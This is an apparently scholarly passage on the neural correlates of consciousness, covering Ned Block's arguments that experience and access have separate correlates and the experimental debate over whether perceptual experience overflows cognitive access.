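*The exclusionary approach to consciousness* (2023) starts from the large number of candidate correlates, citing a survey by Yaron and colleagues of 412 experiments from 2001 to 2019. Among studies of specific visual contents, 137 supported candidates at the back of the brain, 85 supported parietal ones and 71 supported frontal ones. Most experiments that mentioned a theory also supported it, and none of the four leading theories was clearly gaining support relative to the others.

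To shorten the list, researchers would exclude activity that changes while experience stays constant. Three constraints make the results acceptable even to people who distrust reports of faint experiences:

- People only compare experiences, for example by saying whether one picture looks clearer than another. They don't have to identify the point at which an unconscious process becomes conscious.
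- The experiences are vivid, such as a clear picture in front of the person.
- The researcher can check the reports against ordinary perceptual judgements. If someone says it looks as though there is a cup on the table, there should normally be a cup on the table.

The main example is the P3b, which disappears when people see a clear picture without reporting it. If the picture looks the same whether or not they report it, the P3b is not part of what makes it conscious. This excludes only the P3b, not the whole region that produces it, because the same neurons might contribute to experience in some other way, perhaps 100 or 200 milliseconds after the picture appears.

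The weak point is the claim that experience stays the same. The contrasts that Chen and colleagues' participants remembered suggest that clear pictures don't guarantee equal experiences when attention differs.

Like comparing routes to awareness, the approach can also wrongly exclude a correlate if a second system can produce the same experience without it.

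## Block's first argument for two correlates

Sorting brain activity into prerequisites, consequences and the correlate proper assumes that each experience has a single correlate. Ned Block questions this assumption. He distinguishes phenomenal from access consciousness, and one percept could have a different neural correlate for each. Block (2005) argued in *Two neural correlates of consciousness* that the experimental evidence fits two correlates better than one.

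### The dispute with Crick and Koch

The argument grew out of a disagreement about V1. In 1995, Crick and Koch argued that V1 is not part of the NCC:

1. The neural machinery of visual consciousness supplies visual information for the direct control of reasoning and decisions.
2. Frontal areas carry out this control.
3. V1 has no direct connections to frontal areas.
4. V1 is therefore not part of the NCC.

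They based the third step on macaques and extended it tentatively to humans.

In *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Block (1996) replied that the first step is either trivial or unjustified, depending on what "consciousness" means. He called a representation access-conscious if it is poised for direct control of reasoning, reporting and action. In this sense, the first step is true by definition, and the conclusion adds nothing to the anatomical facts. If "consciousness" means experience, the first step needs an argument, because people might experience activity in V1 even if it influenced the frontal lobes only through other areas. Crick and Koch had themselves suggested that visual consciousness consists of reverberating activity in the lower layers of the visual cortex and the thalamus, and V1 might have such activity too.

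Block accepted their conclusion about V1 for another reason. A red apple looks much the same colour in sunlight and lamplight, but V1 cells don't seem to correct for lighting in this way. They also respond to stripes too fine for people to make out. So unless people are badly wrong about their own experience, they don't experience most of what V1 represents.

Crick and Koch's proposals also seemed to place experience and access in different parts of the brain. They located visual experience in circuits of the visual cortex and thalamus, but thought access involves the frontal cortex. Block compared combining experience and access in a single NCC to a mistake by the Florentine Experimenters, who studied heat in the seventeenth century without distinguishing it from temperature. When they tested whether a source could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B. When they measured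 how much ice each source melted in a given time, B came out hotter. The solution was to study heat and temperature separately.

The comparison shows that one word can cover two things, but not that "consciousness" does. Paraffin and ice gave conflicting results, whereas Block's cases of conflict between experience and access were uncertain. Someone who notices that the refrigerator has just stopped humming may feel they had been hearing it all along. They might have experienced the hum without access to it, or had a little of both. A patient described by Hartmann and colleagues could read single words and recognise faces in one part of his visual field, but denied seeing them and said only that "it clicks". This might be access without experience. Block left open the possibility that the two concepts refer to the same thing in the brain, just as "water" and "H2O" refer to the same substance.

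### The phenomenal NCC and the access NCC

By 2005, Block thought there was some evidence for two neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs). He started from Koch's definition of the NCC, which allows a percept to have two NCCs because it can be conscious in two senses.

The phenomenal NCC is the minimal neural basis of the content of an experience, which is what differs between experiencing red and experiencing green. The access NCC is the neural basis of information being sent to the global workspace, where systems for memory, reasoning, planning and decision-making can use it. Block had by then changed his definition of access from being poised for use to being broadcast. The change matters because a content can be available to those systems before any of them has received it.

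Block suggests that the phenomenal NCC in vision is recurrent activity in the sensory areas that represent the content, and that the access NCC is the activation of frontal and parietal areas by visual areas further back.

The phenomenal and access NCCs may overlap. If a content must be experienced before it can be fully accessed, the sensory activity could count either as the first part of the access NCC or as its input. Block considers the choice a matter of terminology. Even if the access NCC includes the whole phenomenal NCC, there are still two correlates, because the phenomenal NCC is sufficient for the experience but not for access.

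His case for two correlates has four main steps:

1. Recurrent sensory activity is the best candidate for the neural basis of an experience's content.
2. Frontal and parietal activation is the best candidate for the neural basis of access.
3. Recurrent sensory activity can occur without this activation.
4. The simplest theory that fits all the evidence counts such activity as experience even when there is no access.

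Supporters of global workspace theory can accept the second and third steps. They will say that sensory activity without broadcast is unconscious, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth step.

### The experience of motion

Block's main example for the first step is the experience of motion, which he links to MT/V5, a visual area near the side of the brain. The area is active when people see things move. Stimulating it in monkeys biases their judgements of direction. People can no longer see motion after damage to both sides of the brain in a region that probably includes MT/V5.

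MT/V5 is also involved when people see motion but nothing is moving. If people stare at a moving pattern and then look at a stationary one, they see an illusory movement called the motion after-effect. The after-effect activates MT/V5, and magnetic pulses to that area disrupt it. Such pulses can also make people see moving flashes.

This is good evidence that MT/V5 contributes to the content of the experience, but activity there may not be enough for the experience to occur. A photograph of someone in mid-movement, such as a discus thrower, also activates the area, although the person doesn't appear to move. Block suggested that the activity probably has to be part of a feedback loop.

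Block relied on an experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001). They gave people one magnetic pulse over MT/V5, which produced a moving flash, and another over V1, which produced a stationary flash in the same part of the visual field. When the V1 pulse came 5 to 45 milliseconds after the MT/V5 pulse, all the participants said that what they saw was mostly stationary. Signals take about this long to travel between the two areas, so the V1 pulse may have disrupted V1 as feedback from MT/V5 arrived. If so, people need this feedback to see the flash move.

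Brain damage provides similar evidence. *Awareness in primary visual cortex* describes the patient GY, who had lost almost all of V1 on the left side. Cowey and Walsh found in 2000 that magnetic pulses over the undamaged half of his brain made him see flashes, but pulses over the surviving visual areas on the damaged side did not.

Neither result shows whether V1 is part of the correlate or only a prerequisite. Both also depend on what people said they saw. Under Block's distinction between experience and access, losing the feedback could have prevented people from accessing the motion but not from experiencing it.

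The feedback may not always be necessary either. Block acknowledged evidence of a pathway from the thalamus to MT that bypasses V1. *Decoupling of early V5 motion processing from visual awareness* (2020) reports an experiment with slow motion (4.4 degrees of visual angle per second) and fast motion (23 degrees per second). Pulses over V5 interfered with accuracy for fast motion as early as 53 milliseconds after it appeared, and the link between this early processing and awareness depended on speed. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* rejects the need for feedback and proposes that signals moving forward through V1 reflect visual experience, while feedback reflects cognition. The role of MT/V5 in experiencing motion is thus better established than the role of its exchange with V1.

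### Losing the competition for broadcast

Supporters of global workspace theory think that representations compete to be broadcast and that only the winner is broadcast. In an attentional blink experiment by Dehaene and colleagues (2003), people rated the visibility of the second target on a continuous scale. When the targets were 260 milliseconds apart, which made the second hardest to see, people rated it as either completely seen or completely unseen and almost never used the middle of the scale.

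Block asked what happens to representations that lose the competition. Suppose MT/V5 represents some motion and exchanges signals with V1, but a representation of a face wins. The motion representation still has the same recurrent activity that seemed to explain the experience of motion in other cases. Block concluded that the person may experience the motion without having access to it. He added that this situation should be common, because the visual system briefly processes many objects in parallel before settling on one or two.

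The ratings are evidence that access is all-or-none. Sergent and colleagues later found a split response to vowels, which is consistent with this. But a visibility scale doesn't show whether an unseen target produced recurrent activity, or whether people experienced the target.

The inference from recurrent activity to experience is also uncertain. In the human studies of motion, people could report what they saw, so recurrent activity normally came with access. These studies therefore can't show whether recurrent activity would be enough for experience without access. Block replied that his opponents can't know that a content becomes an experience only when it is broadcast. He is right, but his reply leaves open whether experience requires broadcasting.

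### Words that people try not to use

Block next drew on an experiment in which a masked word such as "reason" appears briefly, followed by its first three letters, and people have to complete them with a different ending, as in "reader". People avoid the original word more often than chance when it stays on the screen for 250 milliseconds, but use it more often than chance when it stays for only 50. Many researchers concluded that people perceive the word shown for 50 milliseconds unconsciously, so it influences them but they can't deliberately exclude it.

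Visser and Merikle (1999) gave people 15 dollars and took away one dollar for each error, which changed how well they excluded the words. Visser and Merikle thought the money had affected attention. Snodgrass (2002) suggested instead that people had a weak conscious perception of the words, and that the penalties made them more willing to act on it.

In signal detection terms, people would then have separate criteria for avoiding a word and for believing they had seen it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 50-millisecond word produces an internal signal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. People say they saw the word only when the signal exceeds 2, which happens on 16 per cent of trials. Without penalties, they avoid the word when the signal exceeds 1.5, which happens on 31 per cent of trials. Penalties lower this criterion to 0.5, so they avoid the word on 69 per cent of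 trials. On 53 per cent of trials, they now avoid a word they would say they had not seen.

Block thought that people experience the word on trials like these but lack the kind of access needed to report it. He also pointed to a version in which people had to use the masked word if they could. Penalties made no difference there, as Snodgrass's explanation predicts, because people could write the first word that came to mind without deciding whether they had seen it. This is evidence against the idea that penalties increased attention, since more attention should have helped in both versions.

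But we can't tell from the numbers where experience begins, because people would give the same answers whether they experience the word when the signal exceeds 0.5 or only when it exceeds 2. If the threshold is 0.5, they have an unreported experience of the word on those 53 per cent of trials. If it is 2, they avoid the word using unconscious information.

In *Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task*, Sandberg, Del Pin and colleagues (2014) asked sixteen participants to avoid answering with masked Danish words shown for up to 200 milliseconds, then to rate what they had seen on the Perceptual Awareness Scale. When no word appeared, their answers matched the word the computer had chosen 12 per cent of the time by chance. When a word did appear, participants answered with it more often than this if they reported "no experience" or a "weak glimpse", and less often if they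 reported a clearer experience.

Failing to exclude a word therefore doesn't prove that people perceived it unconsciously. Fisk and Haase (2015) reached the same conclusion in a commentary on the experiment, though their own results differed. Their participants failed to exclude words mainly when they gave higher ratings to the presence of a word, and showed no such failure at the two lowest ratings.

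These experiments support the suggestion that supposedly unconscious words can produce weak experiences, but not Block's stronger conclusion. Sandberg and colleagues found that people needed less evidence to report a glimpse than to exclude a word, whereas Block's interpretation requires the reverse. Penalties could perhaps reverse the order, and the study's participants faced none. But a "weak glimpse" on the study's scale has no identifiable content, while Block needs people to experience the word "reason".

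Using successful exclusion as evidence of experience without access is also problematic. To avoid "reason", people have to use the word's identity to control a deliberate answer. Block describes them as thinking that they probably saw no word, but that if they did it was "reason", so they had better write "reader". This looks more like weak access than no access.

### A signal in V1 that doesn't follow the response

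Recordings from monkeys offer more direct evidence. In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, Supèr and colleagues (2001) trained monkeys to move their eyes to a target in one of three places. The target was a patch of short lines at right angles to the lines around it. On catch trials, the monkeys earned a reward by continuing to look at the centre of the screen for half a second.

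Starting about 90 to 100 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, V1 cells responded more strongly to the target than to the background. When the target was easy to see and catch trials were rare, this extra response occurred when the monkeys looked at the target but not when they missed it. The researchers then made the target harder to see by shortening the lines, and varied the share of catch trials. The table shows the results as Block describes them.

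| Length of lines | Share of catch trials | Extra V1 response and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 20% | Strong when the monkey found the target, absent when it did not |
| 4 pixels | 20% | About the same whether or not the monkey found the target |
| 16 pixels | 50% | About the same whether or not the monkey found the target |
| 4 pixels | 0% | Again matched the monkey's behaviour |

Block argues that shorter lines weakened the visual signal, while more catch trials made the monkeys stricter about responding. In either case the signal was close to their criterion, so they sometimes stayed still even though V1 had registered the target. The extra response can't reflect the eye movement or the decision, because it also occurred without them. Block also ruled out attention by assuming, without measuring it, that the monkeys paid more attention to the targets they found.

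He inferred that the response reflects something between the stimulus and access to it, and thought it plausible that this is the experience of the target. In support, he noted that the response disappears under anaesthesia and probably depends on recurrent signals, unlike the basic responses of V1 cells to direction and orientation. Using V1 as evidence was consistent with his 1996 argument that people don't experience most of what it represents, because he now relied on only one late response there. He called that response an indication of the phenomenal NCC, if not part of it.

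The results show convincingly that the monkeys' behaviour can differ even when the V1 response is nearly the same. A change in criterion explains only part of this. A monkey with a stricter criterion will miss some targets that produce a fairly strong signal, but if it decides on the basis of that signal, the signal should still be stronger on average for the targets it finds. Suppose the signal has a standard deviation of 1 and the criterion is set at its average. The average signal should then differ by about 1.6 between found and missed targets. If the brain adds noise three times as large between V1 and the decision, the difference falls to 0.5, which researchers could more easily overlook. The nearly equal responses to found and missed targets therefore suggest that the decision depended heavily on something besides the V1 response.

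That other influence could have affected only access, as Block's interpretation requires, or it could have affected whether the monkey experienced the target, in which case the V1 response would be a prerequisite. Supèr and colleagues place the response at a "perceptual level" between the purely sensory stages and the decision, but perception at that level might or might not be conscious. Those who identify consciousness with access can accept all the recordings and classify the monkey's perception of the missed targets as unconscious. The response disappears under anaesthesia, but this doesn't help to choose between these views, because anaesthesia could remove either a prerequisite or the correlate itself.

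### Evidence beyond report

Many researchers think experiments can't settle this choice, because any theory of consciousness must ultimately rest on what people report. Since reports require access, these researchers conclude that science can study only experiences people can access. Block gave four reasons for rejecting this view.

Block first compared unreported experiences to electrons too far away for their light ever to reach us. Physicists have never observed these electrons, but they can still draw conclusions about them from electrons they have observed. He then argued that no kind of evidence, including reports, is privileged in science. Two computers can produce identical outputs with different programs, so nobody could work out what happens inside them from their outputs alone.

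His third reason was that people can report an experience only if they have a thought about it. Researchers who rely entirely on reports may therefore find the neural basis of these thoughts instead of the neural basis of experience.

Finally, Block argued that researchers can learn what an animal experiences without introspective reports. Cowey and Stoerig studied macaques with blindsight on one side. The monkeys could tell stimuli apart in their blind field, but when the researchers added a button for "nothing", the monkeys preferred to press it. Block thought they were probably indicating that nothing was on the screen, not that they were having no visual experience. Children of three or four have great difficulty thinking about their own mental states, so it would be surprising if the macaques were thinking about theirs.

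These are good reasons to use evidence other than introspective reports. They don't show how to study experience without access, because a monkey that presses a button for "nothing" is using what it perceives to control its action. The comparison with computers shows that internal evidence matters, but not which internal processes amount to experience.

Block later identified a weakness in the comparison with electrons. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), he made a similar comparison with water. We can draw conclusions about unobservable water because we already know that our access to water is not part of what water is. Few people are as sure that access is not part of experience, so extending conclusions from accessed experiences to unaccessed ones assumes part of what Block wanted to establish.

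### "One, not two"

Bernard Baars, who had proposed global workspace theory, and the neurologist Steven Laureys replied to Block in the same journal a few months later. In *One, not two, neural correlates of consciousness* (2005), they agreed that the contents of visual consciousness require the visual cortex, but denied that activity there is sufficient. They cited masking experiments by Dehaene and colleagues, in which activity in the visual cortex did not correlate with consciousness unless parietal and prefrontal areas were also active. They also cited Laureys's studies of patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but seem unaware. When frontal and parietal areas were impaired, there was no evidence of sensory consciousness, although sensory areas still responded to stimulation.

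Baars and Laureys concluded that unconscious processes elsewhere interact with the visual cortex to make visual experience possible. Some parietal neurons, for example, map the space around the body. Without them, objects on the opposite side disappear from experience, but stimulating these neurons directly produces no experience. Baars and Laureys compared these neurons with the brainstem systems that keep people awake, which are also necessary but not sufficient. They saw no reason to call any of this a second kind of consciousness, and wrote that all we need is "consciously-mediated access" to largely unconscious brain capacities.

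Block titled his published reply *The Merely Verbal Problem of Consciousness* (2005). Whether to use the phrase "access consciousness" is a verbal matter, but even without the phrase, one can ask whether having an experience has the same neural basis as making its content available. Block had made this point in 1996, when he wrote that whether there are two phenomena or one is not a verbal issue.

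The comparison with the brainstem also fits Block's view better than Baars and Laureys suggest. He agreed that recurrent activity between MT/V5 and V1 would produce no experience if isolated in a bottle. He proposed this activity only as the core phenomenal NCC, and the core excludes background conditions. If parietal neurons support experience as the brainstem does, they belong to the total NCC, and the core could still lie in the visual cortex.

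The substantive disagreement is over whether experience would survive without the areas responsible for access. Block suspected that it would, more or less unchanged. He cited experiments by Nakamura and Mishkin, who removed frontal, parietal and upper temporal areas from one half of monkeys' brains and cut off visual input to the other half. The monkeys had an intact visual system on one side but behaved as if blind. When the researchers spared the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, the monkeys moved their eyes and heads as if exploring what was in front of them, whereas monkeys without V1 stare fixedly. These movements are a reason not to equate unresponsiveness with blindness, but unconscious vision could also guide them.

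The evidence from vegetative patients has a similar weakness, because researchers can't infer a lack of experience from a lack of outward response. Block described a patient who met the criteria for a vegetative state when Owen and colleagues (2006) tested her. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, her premotor cortex became active, as it does in healthy people, and stayed active for 30 seconds until they asked her to stop. She seems to have understood and followed the instruction, so hers is not a case of experience without access.

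Baars returned to the dispute after Block published a longer argument in 2007. In *Global Workspace Theory Emerges Unscathed*, he and Shanahan objected that Block was using an outdated and imprecise concept of access and confusing the global workspace with working memory. This criticism is more serious than the one about terminology, because being available to other systems, being broadcast to them and being held in memory may each have a different neural basis. If so, researchers have to decide which of these they mean by "access" before they can look for the access NCC.

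### The same activity under different theories

The table compares how the same brain activity is classified under global workspace theory, under the view that recurrent sensory activity is the only correlate, and under Block's view.

| Activity | Global workspace theory | Sensory activity as the only correlate | Block's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent activity in sensory areas | Prerequisite, which also supplies the content | Correlate proper | Correlate of experience, and normally a prerequisite of access |
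| Activation of frontal and parietal areas by sensory areas | Correlate proper | Consequence | Correlate of access, and often a consequence of experience |
| Choosing which button to press | Consequence | Consequence | Consequence of access |

Higher-order theorists divide the activity in yet another way. *Theories of Consciousness*, a survey by Block, discusses a version in which the higher-order representation is a thought that one is having the experience. Activity underlying this thought would then be part of the correlate of experience, even if it occurred in the frontal lobes.

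The choice of theory also changes what other results mean. Patients with prefrontal damage need a masked target to stay visible for longer before they report seeing it. The damage could have affected the correlate itself, as the workspace view allows, or it could have reduced access to a target that the patients still experienced, as Block's view allows. The VAN could be a sign of the phenomenal NCC, but a workspace theorist could treat it as a prerequisite.

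However, dividing consciousness into experience and access does not give every rejected candidate a new role. The P3b disappears when people see clear stimuli without having to do a task on them, so it isn't necessary for experience. If those stimuli are still broadcast to other systems, it isn't necessary for access either.

For an experimenter, a second correlate adds another term to the difference between seen and unseen trials:

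D = P + E + A + K

Here P stands for the prerequisites, E for the correlate of experience, A for the correlate of access, and K for the consequences of both. Comparing different routes to awareness can remove much of P, and not asking participants for a report can remove much of K. To separate E from A, researchers need to change access while experience stays the same, and they need evidence that experience did stay the same.

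Block thought patients with visual extinction might provide a test. These patients can identify a single object on either side, but when there is one on each side, they say they see only the one on the right. Rees and colleagues studied one such patient, G.K. When he denied seeing a face on the left, his fusiform face area, a region in the temporal lobe that responds to faces, was almost as active as when he reported seeing one. In 2005, Block proposed checking whether the relevant part of V1 was also exchanging signals with this area, and whether the activity included the enhanced response that Supèr and colleagues had found. If both were true, he would count this as evidence that G.K. experienced the face.

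By 2007, Block had set out the difficulty with this case. G.K. might have experienced the face without knowing it, the activity might have been only part of the core neural basis of the experience, or some background condition might have been missing. G.K. would deny seeing a face under any of these explanations. Finding recurrent activity would not decide between them, because a workspace theorist could still say that the experience also requires access.

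Block had previously argued that people can have experiences they can't access. He now argued mainly for a weaker claim, that access is not part of what experience is. Access might still be causally necessary for experience, just as bananas need air and light to grow but are not made of them. On this view, experience and access could have different correlates even if they always occurred together.

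## Block's second argument: experiencing more than can be reported

The case of G.K. illustrates a general problem, which Block called the methodological puzzle. Researchers start from experiences that people can report, and all of these come with access. They can't tell from the reports whether access is part of the correlate or only accompanies it, however many experiences they study.

Block's 2007 solution was to argue that if people experience more things at once than they can access, then experience and access must depend on at least partly different systems. He described experience as overflowing access, and took most of his evidence from experiments on memory for things people had just seen.

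### Cues that come after the display has gone

In an experiment published in 1960, the psychologist George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds. They said they had seen all or almost all of the letters, but could name only about four. When Sperling played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters had disappeared, to indicate the top, middle or bottom row, people could name three or four letters from that row. They couldn't know in advance which row it would be, so they must have kept about this much information on every row. At an average of 3.5 letters a row, they had kept information on 10.5 of the 12 letters.

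This information seemed to last a few hundred milliseconds at most. Landman and colleagues (2003) found that it lasts longer if people only have to detect a change. They showed eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again. A line pointed to one rectangle, and people said whether that rectangle's orientation had changed. The line could appear with the first display, during the blank or with the second display.

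The researchers estimated how many rectangles people had kept in memory, correcting for guesses. Suppose someone has kept K of N items. If the line points to one of these, the answer is correct. If it points to any other, the person guesses "changed" with probability g. The rates of hits (H) and false alarms (F) are then:

H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the second from the first gives K = N(H − F). For example, someone with 75 per cent hits and 25 per cent false alarms on eight rectangles has kept 8 × 0.5 = 4 of them.

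Sligte and colleagues (2008) did a similar experiment with up to 32 shapes, either in black and white or in red on an equally bright grey. The table gives the capacities that Block reported in 2007.

| When the cue appeared | Landman and colleagues, 8 rectangles | Sligte and colleagues, 32 shapes |
|---|---|---|
| With the first display | Almost 8 | – |
| 10 ms after the first display | – | Close to 32 (black and white), about 17 (red and grey) |
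| Later in the blank | 6 to 7, for up to 1.5 seconds | About 16 for both |
| With the second display | 4 | A little over 4 |

In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), Block gives 30 and 20 for the earliest cue instead of 32 and 17, but the pattern is the same.

A large store in the retina would not be evidence about experience, because the retina isn't part of the correlate. Comparing black and white shapes with red shapes on an equally bright grey helped to rule out the retina as the store's location. Rods, the colour-blind retinal cells that respond for longest, barely distinguish the red from the grey. The black and white shapes therefore had an advantage at first, but it had gone after a second. A flash of light just after the display also removed it. A flash a second later had no effect, whereas a patterned mask at that point cut capacity to about four.

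The later store, called fragile visual short-term memory, therefore seems to be in the cortex. It can last four seconds in people with a lot of practice. Block adds that brain imaging found signs of it in V4 but not in earlier visual areas, and that a magnetic pulse to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impaired working memory but not this store. This is good evidence that the visual system briefly holds much more than people can report.

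### From information to experience

The brain could hold all this information unconsciously. Block thinks people experience it consciously because they say they saw all or almost all of the items. On his interpretation, they experience the particular shape of each letter, but working memory limits them to identifying about four.

A cue can give people access to any row, so Block doesn't claim that any of the letters is inaccessible. But most letters must go unaccessed on each trial, just as most people must lose a lottery that any of them could win. By "access" he still means actual broadcast, not availability.

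Dehaene and Naccache argued in 2001 that the impression of seeing everything is an illusion. People can see any letter they attend to, so they assume they were already seeing it, much as someone might think a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they look. Block replied that people have the same impression when nobody asks them to pick out particular letters.

He also cited an experiment in which Loftus and colleagues flashed two sets of 12 dots, one after the other, that together filled all but one position in a five-by-five grid. The better people were at finding the empty position, the more the two sets looked to them like a single grid. This suggests that people can judge fairly accurately whether an image has persisted. It is weaker evidence that they experience the shape of every letter in a Sperling display.

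### The mesh between psychology and neuroscience

Block then connected the difference in capacity to the brain:

1. People experience more items than working memory can hold.
2. Prefrontal areas control working memory and limit its capacity.
3. In the visual cortex, representations that lose the competition to enter the workspace can be almost as strong as those that win.
4. If the strong losers are experiences, provided they involve recurrent activity, this explains why experience has the larger capacity. If experience requires the workspace, there is no such explanation.
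5. The neural basis of experience therefore probably doesn't include the machinery of access.

The limit of about four appears in different tasks. Hauser and colleagues put apple slices into two buckets while free-ranging macaques watched. The monkeys chose four slices over three, but chose at random between three and eight. Other researchers found that prefrontal neurons fire while monkeys hold something in memory, and that prefrontal damage impairs delayed responses but not immediate ones.

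For the third step, Block relied on an experiment by Kouider and colleagues (2007). People searched for an upper-case word while a lower-case word also appeared. When no mask hid the lower-case word, they said they were aware of it but could hardly identify it. The lower-case word strongly activated visual areas but not the frontal network. Kouider and colleagues called such states preconscious, meaning that they would become conscious with attention. Block objected that calling them unconscious only because people can't report them assumes the answer.

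Block called the fit between the two sets of findings a mesh, and treated it as a reason to accept the theory that produces it. This is an inference to the best explanation, since he doesn't claim to have observed an experience without access. He compared this reasoning with measuring the moon. Astronomers can check their measurements only against other measurements, but they can build models of the moon and of their own errors, and keep the combination that fits best. Likewise, researchers don't have to decide first whether access is part of experience, because they can test whole theories that include an answer.

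The method is reasonable, but here the argument depends almost entirely on its first step, the claim that experience has a larger capacity than access. Strong losing representations would let a late cue retrieve any row even if they were unconscious, and they can explain the difference in capacity only if the difference exists. Block predicted that the unaccessed letters would turn out to involve recurrent activity, but a workspace theorist could accept that result too.

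### A general impression of letters

Kouider and colleagues (2010) propose that before the cue, people are conscious only of a general impression or of scattered fragments, and that the details are unconscious until the cue draws attention to them. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, develops a similar interpretation. He points out that when people report seeing an array of letters, this doesn't mean they experienced a K in one place and an M in another. Attention can make an unconscious stimulus conscious, so the cue could do the same for one row.

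Kouider's group tested for such partial impressions by including a few rotated or flipped letters. People sometimes reported seeing the normal letter, but only when the altered one was in an uncued row. This suggests that they filled in shapes they expected.

Block replied that the letters were faint and followed by a mask, which weakened the image the experiment was meant to study. People named only 1.47 letters from a cued row, equivalent to about 4.4 for the whole display, which is hardly more than working memory holds. Even so, the illusion caused errors only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. The experiment also tested what people remembered of the uncued rows after the cue, but the argument concerns what they experienced before it.

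Block also found it hard to understand what it would be like to see a letter of no particular shape, or a rectangle that is neither upright nor on its side. He doubted that unconscious memory is good enough to explain the results. When Soto and colleagues used a mask to hide a single grating, people who reported seeing nothing correctly compared its tilt with that of a later grating only slightly more than 55 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

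That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Soto and colleagues had to make their grating nearly invisible, whereas people in Landman's experiment looked at clear rectangles for half a second. If those rectangles were unconscious only because people hadn't attended to them, they could have left much stronger traces than a masked grating. Block's objection to shapeless letters is better, but it doesn't apply to fragments of letters, which he himself allows for if they are detailed enough to tell one letter from another.

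### A cue that changes the experience

The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that a late cue may help determine what people experience. If so, their success in reporting the cued row wouldn't show that they had already experienced all the rows. Late cues do help people report faint stripes they would otherwise miss, but Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, accepts that they may do so by preserving an experience instead of creating one.

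Phillips also suggested that people in the change experiments might never experience the cued rectangle, and that an unconscious trace of it could guide their guesses. In response, Block pointed to a version of the experiment that used pictures of objects. After detecting a change, people could often pick out the original object from four options, which he took as a sign that they remembered it consciously. By this measure, people held about four detailed representations in the fragile store but only slightly more than one in working memory. Phillips replied that the original object might simply feel more familiar than the others because the brain had already processed it. This is possible, but the feeling of familiarity would then have to explain everything that a visual memory would explain.

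### Whether the claim can be tested

Cohen and Dennett (2011) objected that nobody could confirm or refute that experience without access exists, so the idea has no place in science. Block answered that they had confused unaccessed experiences with inaccessible ones. Overflow requires only that some experiences are unaccessed, and a cue can reveal information about any item.

That answers the objection that the experiences are inaccessible in principle. But it doesn't provide a test, because once a cue gives people access to a letter, they are no longer in the state Block wants to know about. Phillips adds that the opposite hypothesis, that experience requires access, is equally hard to test, so this difficulty can't make only one of the views unscientific.

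Schlicht also objects to Block's conclusion about the brain. He takes Block to hold that experience and access have different, non-overlapping neural bases, and considers this highly problematic given the evidence, particularly on how attention relates to consciousness. But in 2007 Block argued only that the neural basis of experience doesn't include the machinery of access, and he accepted that each can influence the other. His view is compatible with evidence that attention strengthens experience, though it would count against him if sensory activity could never produce an experience without attention.

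Schlicht also argues that experience can't be separate from access if, as Block holds, every experience involves some awareness of itself. Block had tried to avoid this conclusion by distinguishing such awareness from noticing an experience or thinking about it. For example, a mouse may be conscious of cheese without thinking about its own visual sensations.

### What missing reports can rule out

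If experience can occur without access, some of the usual evidence against candidate correlates is weaker. Researchers often exclude a brain area because it represents things that people say they don't see. V1, for example, responds to flickering colours that people say they see as a single colour.

Kozuch (2015), in *The Received Method for Ruling Out Brain Areas from Being NCC Undermines Itself*, argues that this method can't work. If people never report an area's content, a good explanation is that the content is inaccessible. But people would fail to report inaccessible content whether or not they experienced it:

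P(no report | experienced, inaccessible) = P(no report | not experienced, inaccessible) = 1

Since the missing reports are equally likely either way, they provide no evidence that the content is unconscious.

This follows if researchers already know that the content is inaccessible. If they don't, missing reports are still some evidence that people don't experience it. Suppose a researcher gives equal probability to three possibilities: people experience the content and can access it, they experience it but can't access it, or they don't experience it. Consistently missing reports exclude the first. The probability that people experience the content then falls from two-thirds to one-half, and further missing reports won't lower it.

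Kozuch is therefore right that reports alone can't rule an area out. His point also weakens one of Block's arguments, since in 1996 Block used such mismatches to conclude that people don't experience most of what V1 represents. Kozuch considers an alternative Block suggested in 2007, which is to identify the type of neural activity behind clear cases of experience and then look for it elsewhere. But researchers would first have to know whether that type includes access.

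### A puzzle for both sides

According to Phillips, Block bet in 2012 that researchers would settle within ten years whether experience requires access. In 2018 Phillips saw no sign of a consensus, and described a general way to resist any claim to have found experience without access. One can accept whatever the researchers say about the information in the brain but deny that all of it is conscious.

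Vandenbroucke and colleagues found that people's confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well for fragile memory and for working memory. They concluded that the contents of fragile memory are conscious. Phillips replied that they had measured confidence only for items that a cue had already brought to attention. The results don't show what people knew about the other items.

Supporters of overflow can equally well explain results that seem to count against it. Bronfman and colleagues found that people naming letters from one row could also judge how varied the colours in the other rows were, and argued that people must have experienced the individual colours. Ward and colleagues then found that most people reported only a general sense of colour, and that nobody noticed when the colours in those rows swapped places. These findings don't rule out overflow, because Bronfman and colleagues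 had already proposed that the individual colours never enter working memory. If so, people couldn't report or compare the colours even if they had experienced them.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a more systematic approach. Researchers would collect many possible signs of consciousness, such as particular types of learning or synchronised brain rhythms, and look for groups of signs that occur together. If they found two groups, one might correspond to experience and the other to access. Phillips objects that the two groups might equally correspond to preconscious processing and to consciousness with access. He concludes that we don't know whether consciousness requires access, and don't yet know how to find out.

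This is a fair verdict on the evidence from cues, but it doesn't make every interpretation equally plausible. Block can still argue that his theory fits what people say with fewer extra assumptions. The size of that advantage depends on how much weight we give to people's impression that they saw everything.

Even if that impression is correct, experience might not overflow access. Block equates access with entry into working memory, which holds about four items. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks perception is also broadcast in a second way, which has a much larger capacity because the stimulus supports it. Gross and Flombaum (2017), in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?*, argue that the cueing experiments don't support Block, and reject the usual picture of a series of memory stores, each with a smaller capacity than the last. If either proposal is right, people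 could have rich experience and equally rich access to it.

### From a workspace to a playground

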